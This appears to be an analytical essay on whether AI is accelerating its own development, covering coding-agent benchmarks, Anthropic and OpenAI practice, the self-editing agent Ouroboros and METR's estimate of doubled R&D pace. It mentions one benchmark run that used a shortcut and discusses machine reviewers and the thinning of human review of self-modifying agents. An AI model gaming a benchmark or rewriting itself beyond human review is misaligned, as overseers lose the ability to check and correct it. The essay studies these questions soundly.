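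Agents told to avoid particular bad habits wrote much tidier code, with GPT-5.5's erosion falling from 0.49 to 0.21. Most models' code still got worse from step to step, though GPT-5.4's improved. GPT-5.5 passed every test in 9.2 per cent of steps, down from 14.8 per cent without the instructions. Code that was tidier by these measures did not help the agents get later steps right. Any benefit may take more than the three to eight steps in each problem to appear, or the measures may not capture what makes code hard for an agent to change.

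A related benchmark, *SWE-Milestone* (2026), has 98 milestones and requires agents to build on their own code. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on this benchmark fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

### Maintaining code that people wrote

In the SWE-CI benchmark, agents start with an existing Python project and try to reach a version that its developers produced, on average, 233 days and 71 saved changes later. One agent, the architect, studies the tests the code still fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent edits the code to meet them, the system runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The original release had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226.

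The score gives later rounds more weight, to reward agents whose early work leaves the code easy to extend. It averages the share of the gap in passing tests that the agent has closed after each round, weighting round i by γ^i, where γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent closes 50, 60 and 60 per cent of the gap over three rounds, and another closes 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The first agent scores higher when γ = 1, by 57 to 53, but the second scores higher when γ = 2, by 69 to 59.

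Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. In over three-quarters of the tasks, most models broke something that had worked. Only two models, both Claude Opus, got through more than half the tasks without breaking anything. The biggest gains came in the first four rounds. Breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but this is weak evidence of a general trend, because 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those from 2026 improved the most. The tests date from early 2026, so current models would probably do better.

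On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the human developers had, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The models also changed fewer lines than people did, which seems to conflict with the verbose code in SlopCodeBench. This may be because an agent working in a well-organised project can fit a small change into the existing structure, while an agent that starts from nothing has to create it. In both cases, the agents tended to do what the current task needed and put off reorganising the code.

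### Routine clean-up

Neither benchmark sets aside time for cleaning up code, as companies can. A team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, directed agents that wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 accepted changes. He estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

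The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results. That is a fifth of the working week, so each change took 1.25 times as long. If each change would otherwise take 1 per cent longer than the last, and clean-up prevents this entirely, it saves time overall after about 45 changes. The team's problem was that the agents' output kept growing while clean-up time stayed at one day a week.

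The engineers therefore wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared code instead of writing a new version of a common routine. Agents now regularly scan the codebase for violations and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Automatic checks also enforce a fixed set of layers in each part of the product and reject any dependency between layers that runs in the wrong direction. When an agent breaks one of these rules, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem.

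In SlopCodeBench, agents received advice about quality but did not repair old code between steps. OpenAI's routine includes both advice and repairs, which may be why the product remained workable at a much larger size. Lopopolo gives no measurements of code quality or of the cost of each change over time, and he says the team does not know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports a more direct judgement of quality, though it is still an opinion. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but not everyone agreed. The company also says that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this long-postponed work would have taken a person four years. Machines may add clutter faster than people do,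 but they also make it practical to clean up code that people would have left alone.

### Machines as reviewers

A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can enter the main codebase. When the company tried the reviewer on old changes, it found that reviewing all of them would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because the company's existing checks had missed those bugs. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raised. According to the company, its engineers wrote the code in question. A Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because the two could share the same misunderstandings.

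Ouroboros relies on machine reviewers for changes to itself. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe it as an agent that can rewrite its own harness. (Yampolskiy, who distinguished the levels of self-improvement in 2015, is one of the authors.) A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent notices a fault in its work, receives a suggestion, or sets itself the task of finding an improvement.
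2. It writes the change, and automatic checks run on it.
3. The system records a fingerprint of the exact change, and a panel of language models reviews it against a written constitution.
4. If enough reviewers take part and the panel approves, the system confirms that the fingerprint still matches and saves the change. The agent then runs on the new code.

A person does not approve each change. The human operator chooses how much the agent may edit and whether another model also reviews each change against the whole codebase. The operator also controls spending and can shut everything down with a command that the agent never processes.

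One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days up to August 2026 and talked to about 3,600 people. They could complain and suggest changes, but Hope decided how to respond. After people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the cause and added a safeguard. It also discovered without help that its reviews of its own code were failing because it was giving the reviewing model too much text, so it wrote code to select the most important files.

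Hope's code received 1,085 changes of this kind, and the agent wrote 94.2 per cent of them. The panel had recently been blocking 63.5 per cent of attempts, but no independent check shows whether it blocked and accepted the right changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. Hope's register of recurring faults lists 40 types and 659 recurrences, but does not show how many came after a supposed fix.

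Ouroboros did very well on several benchmarks. It scored 86.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, after the researchers removed one result that had used a shortcut. The tests used frozen versions from a separate line of development, with self-editing switched off. They show that the harness is good, but they don't show whether Hope stayed as easy to change after many edits.

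### Whether people need to read the code

Tyler forecast that people would review machine-written code less often as they came to trust it, and this now looks largely right about the direction of change. At OpenAI, human review of changes is optional, and agents do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's engineers still review code, but they correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier.

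Lopopolo's team cut back on review partly out of trust and partly because, he says, checking by people had become the bottleneck. He argues that when agents produce so much, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This reasoning works for an internal product whose faults are easy to reverse. It would be a poor argument for reducing review of software that controls a medical device, or of a compiler whose mistakes pass into every program it translates.

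Anthropic likewise expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If review took a fifth of the working week before, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 160% of the working week.

Carlini is more worried about what happens without review. He writes that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, and he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Yet his most useful contributions came from noticing what kept going wrong and building a check for it, rather than from reading 100,000 lines. OpenAI's engineers did much the same when they turned their Friday clean-ups into rules. A person can write such a rule once, and applying it to every later change takes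 almost no human time. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on martinfowler.com, similarly recommends directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

Human review of every change is probably a bottleneck, and code can stay usable without it if people keep improving the automatic checks. But people have to understand a system fairly well to see which check is missing, and they get much of that understanding from reading and writing its code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

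An agent might learn to notice missing checks itself, as Hope did when its own reviews failed. To test this, agents could add 200 features to each of two copies of the same program, with people reviewing the changes to only one copy. A single agent would then add 20 more features to both. If the extra features took about as much work in each copy, human review was not what kept the code maintainable.

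## Whether the feedback is strong enough to last

An agent that rewrites its harness still relies on a language model that it cannot change. AI companies run a wider loop, in which staff use the current model to write training code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model, which then takes on more of the same work. But people take part in every generation, and the companies keep buying chips and hiring staff, so better models alone do not show that the improvement sustains itself.

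### How much of the work Claude does

In early 2025, before the launch of the coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. The share had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, and according to a securities filing in October, it was over 90 per cent in September.

Writing code is only part of AI research and development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the whole process AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. On this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led"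 means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

The 26 per cent figure measures a share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the real gain is probably larger.

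People still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested part of this judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

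Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are poor. A model that improves on 64 of the poor ones but only 200 of the other 900 would do no better than the researcher on 736 of the 1,000. The comparison between models is fairer, since they all faced the same moments. With 129 moments, chance would typically shift each percentage by about 4 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real.

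### How much faster the research goes

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The typical answer was four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR study the year before, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

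Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that output per researcher rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work.

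Kwa mainly doubts how much the extra code is worth. In the METR study, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. His colleagues also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times the output. According to the October filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. By the same method, that would imply 6.7 times the research. A jump from 2.8 to 6.7 in one quarter is hard to believe, so the volume of code is probably becoming a worse guide to research output.

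### The condition for sustained acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a loop would speed up without any growth in outside inputs. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. The speed of progress is dA/dt, the amount A rises per unit of time, and the growth rate is dA/dt divided by A.

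The elasticity E is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1 per cent, with everything else fixed. Since the growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, it changes by about E − 1 per cent. If E is 0.8, each 1 per cent improvement in the algorithms lowers the growth rate by about 0.2 per cent, so growth gradually slows. If E is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, as with compound interest. The growth rate rises as the algorithms improve only if E is above 1. The equations from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson have the same dividing line, at a power of 1.

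Two feedback paths contribute to E:

E = a + b × c

The first path, a, runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones. Researchers can build on what they have, but they have also used up the easier ideas. The second path runs through the models, since better algorithms make a model more capable (c) and a more capable model helps find further improvements (b).

Suppose a is 0.4, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes models 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent (b = 0.2). Then E is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^0.8, or 1.74, but because A has also doubled, the growth rate falls to 1.74/2, or 87 per cent of what it was. If models become twice as useful to researchers, so that b is 0.4, E rises to 1.2 and doubling A raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent.

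Human involvement is not part of the condition. A company could automate all its research and still have an E below 1, in which case it would get a large speed-up that then faded. Good did not allow for this in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

E can also fall after a promising start. Speeding up one part of training, as AlphaEvolve did with Gemini's kernel, helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, and some of those tasks have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's full speed can only get twice as fast.

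### Fifteen per cent needed, nine estimated

Nobody has measured b directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split it into the extra research effort that a more capable model provides and the extra progress that this effort brings. Rearranging the condition then gives three factors whose product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. On their estimates, both have been tripling each year, so the ratio is 1.
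2. The increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. The number of points that better algorithms add. They estimate 6.5 points each time A grows 2.72-fold, the natural unit for continuous growth, by assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does.

The second factor must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

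Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If engineers' productivity has since quadrupled, each point raised it by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). If each point had raised it by 15 per cent, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

The 9 per cent figure is generous because it uses the staff's own estimate of their productivity and treats that productivity as the whole of research effort, which also includes experiments on expensive chips. But it may understate the recent return, because it is an average and the return seems to be rising. If the first eight points had made staff only 1.4 times as productive and the last eight had supplied the rest of the gain, the recent return would be about 14 per cent a point, close to the threshold.

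The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated return. If research inputs were instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Inputs may well be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration therefore gives only a modest reason to doubt that AI development had passed the threshold.

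### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for the acceleration directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

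METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration.

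Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a previous estimate was about 1.7. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which was possible with only the public models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

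Outsiders cannot check most of this. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already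 crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

A doubled pace is strong evidence that the loop has become useful, but weaker evidence about E. E depends on whether one speed-up makes the next easier when inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to vaguer work such as deciding what to research.

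### Waiting for chips

A researcher with a new training method has to train test models to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast but the number of chips stays the same, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

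Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple formula for how staff productivity affects AI progress. The rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how fast staff work and compute is the computing power for experiments. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of overall progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or 2.14, times as fast. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76 times as fast.

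The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. The choice makes a large difference:

| Speed of staff | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.15 times | 1.31 times | 1.42 times |
| 4 times | 1.34 times | 1.76 times | 2.09 times |
| 10 times | 1.66 times | 2.70 times | 3.67 times |
| 30 times | 2.18 times | 4.66 times | 7.54 times |

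METR's figures allow a rough check. If AI caused 80 per cent of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. With an exponent of 0.55 and no extra chips, staff would have to be working about 3.8 times as fast. That is close to what staff reported to Anthropic in March, but well above two outside figures, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Redwood Research's April guess of 1.55. Either AI helps researchers more than these outsiders thought, or something else contributed to the speed-up.

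Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the cause was largely additional computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it, because their ideas need testing. If AI doubles research labour relative to its previous trend, and experimental computing power also doubles relative to its own, algorithms improve twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made them improve only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI accounts for 46 per cent of the gain. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. METR's finding about training computing power does not rule this out, since a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow faster.

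The disagreement affects what the doubled pace shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that only labour sped up, and that this rules out the strictest views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. If Tadepalli is right that chips sped up too, the episode doesn't test those views. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips could slow progress later. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he did, but he thinks it could "go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating.

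In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if Anthropic needs many chips to discover better algorithms and fewer to train each finished model. Kaplan's account makes a shortage of chips for final training runs look less serious and a shortage for experiments look more serious.

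Some algorithms may also be useful only in very large training runs. Researchers cannot benefit from them until they can afford such runs, however quickly AI invents them. Cunningham and colleagues think this may explain part of the past record, but the record could also reflect what people chose to look for. Companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to search for methods that work well on only a few chips.

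### Judgement and harder ideas

Human judgement could limit progress as Claude takes over the rest of the work. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people would concentrate on choosing them and so steer far more research. It is easier to accept that people would steer more research than that progress would compound. If setting directions takes 5 per cent of the work and Claude does the other 95 per cent instantly, each person can steer up to 20 times as much research. After that, making Claude better at its share adds nothing. Further gains require the human share to keep shrinking, so the argument depends on Claude's judgement improving after all.

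There are some signs that the feedback is strong enough to last. Besides the 129 decisions, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude again judged the results. In one case, Claude investigated why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, although somebody had given it the problem. It tested one setting after another and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take a person two or three days.

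Kwa's analysis is indirect evidence against the strictest form of this bottleneck. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to the thinking and planning around it, and that work had not sped up, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most have doubled their output of code, but they produced eight times as much. Some of the extra code may have been of little use, but Kwa doubts that this explains the whole difference.

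A more general problem is that new ideas get harder to find, for machines as well as people. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Recent AI research suggests that new methods can sometimes make discoveries easier. Davidson thinks that part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and which made progress easier for everyone. Such a method speeds up progress until the easier discoveries run out. METR's figures give no evidence that AI discovered this method, though it might discover the next one.

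The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's term "lossy" self-improvement fits a loop with these frictions. If a tenfold increase in researchers' speed becomes a 2.7-fold increase in the pace of progress, as in the table above, and part of that gain is then lost as ideas get harder to find, the loop still speeds up progress, but by much less than it speeds up researchers. Whether these losses end the acceleration depends on the strength of the whole loop, which could still have an E above 1.

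### Flatline, explosion or neither

AI development has so far been closer to steady progress than to either extreme of Yudkowsky's "flatline or FOOM", which left little room for anything in between. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that three of four measures of progress had sped up. Two straight lines fitted best. The second, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, starts with a jump and rises two to three times as steeply as the first. Several curves fitted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

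The length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate used to double about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so this measure too is growing roughly twice as fast as before.

One doubling of the pace is compatible with almost any value of E. Suppose algorithms are improving threefold a year, and outside inputs then stop growing. The table shows the growth rate relative to its starting value:

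| Years later | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1 | 8.26 |

With E at 1.2, growth in theory becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. But the pace takes 2.3 years to double for the first time, and until then it would look much like ordinary progress. With E at 0.8, progress slows if inputs stay fixed, but enough growth in chips and staff can keep it steady, and a new training method can double its pace for a while. Anthropic's recent record is consistent with either value.

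The pace of progress could also double at regular intervals, which would be neither a flatline nor an explosion in the mathematical sense, because the pace would never become infinite. If it doubled every year, progress would be 32 times as fast after five years, and a year of progress at the original pace would take about 11 days. People would find that very hard to follow. Yudkowsky would then have been partly right about how the process feels later, although wrong about how it starts.

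The companies might also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company should stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In his reply, Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind and writes that, while alignment remains uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

An experiment could give a much better estimate of E than the public record does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. If teams with a newer model made much faster progress than teams with an older model and the same chips, the feedback would be strong. If the teams with the newer model mostly waited for experiments to finish, much of the progress attributed to AI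 in the headline figures would be due to more chips.
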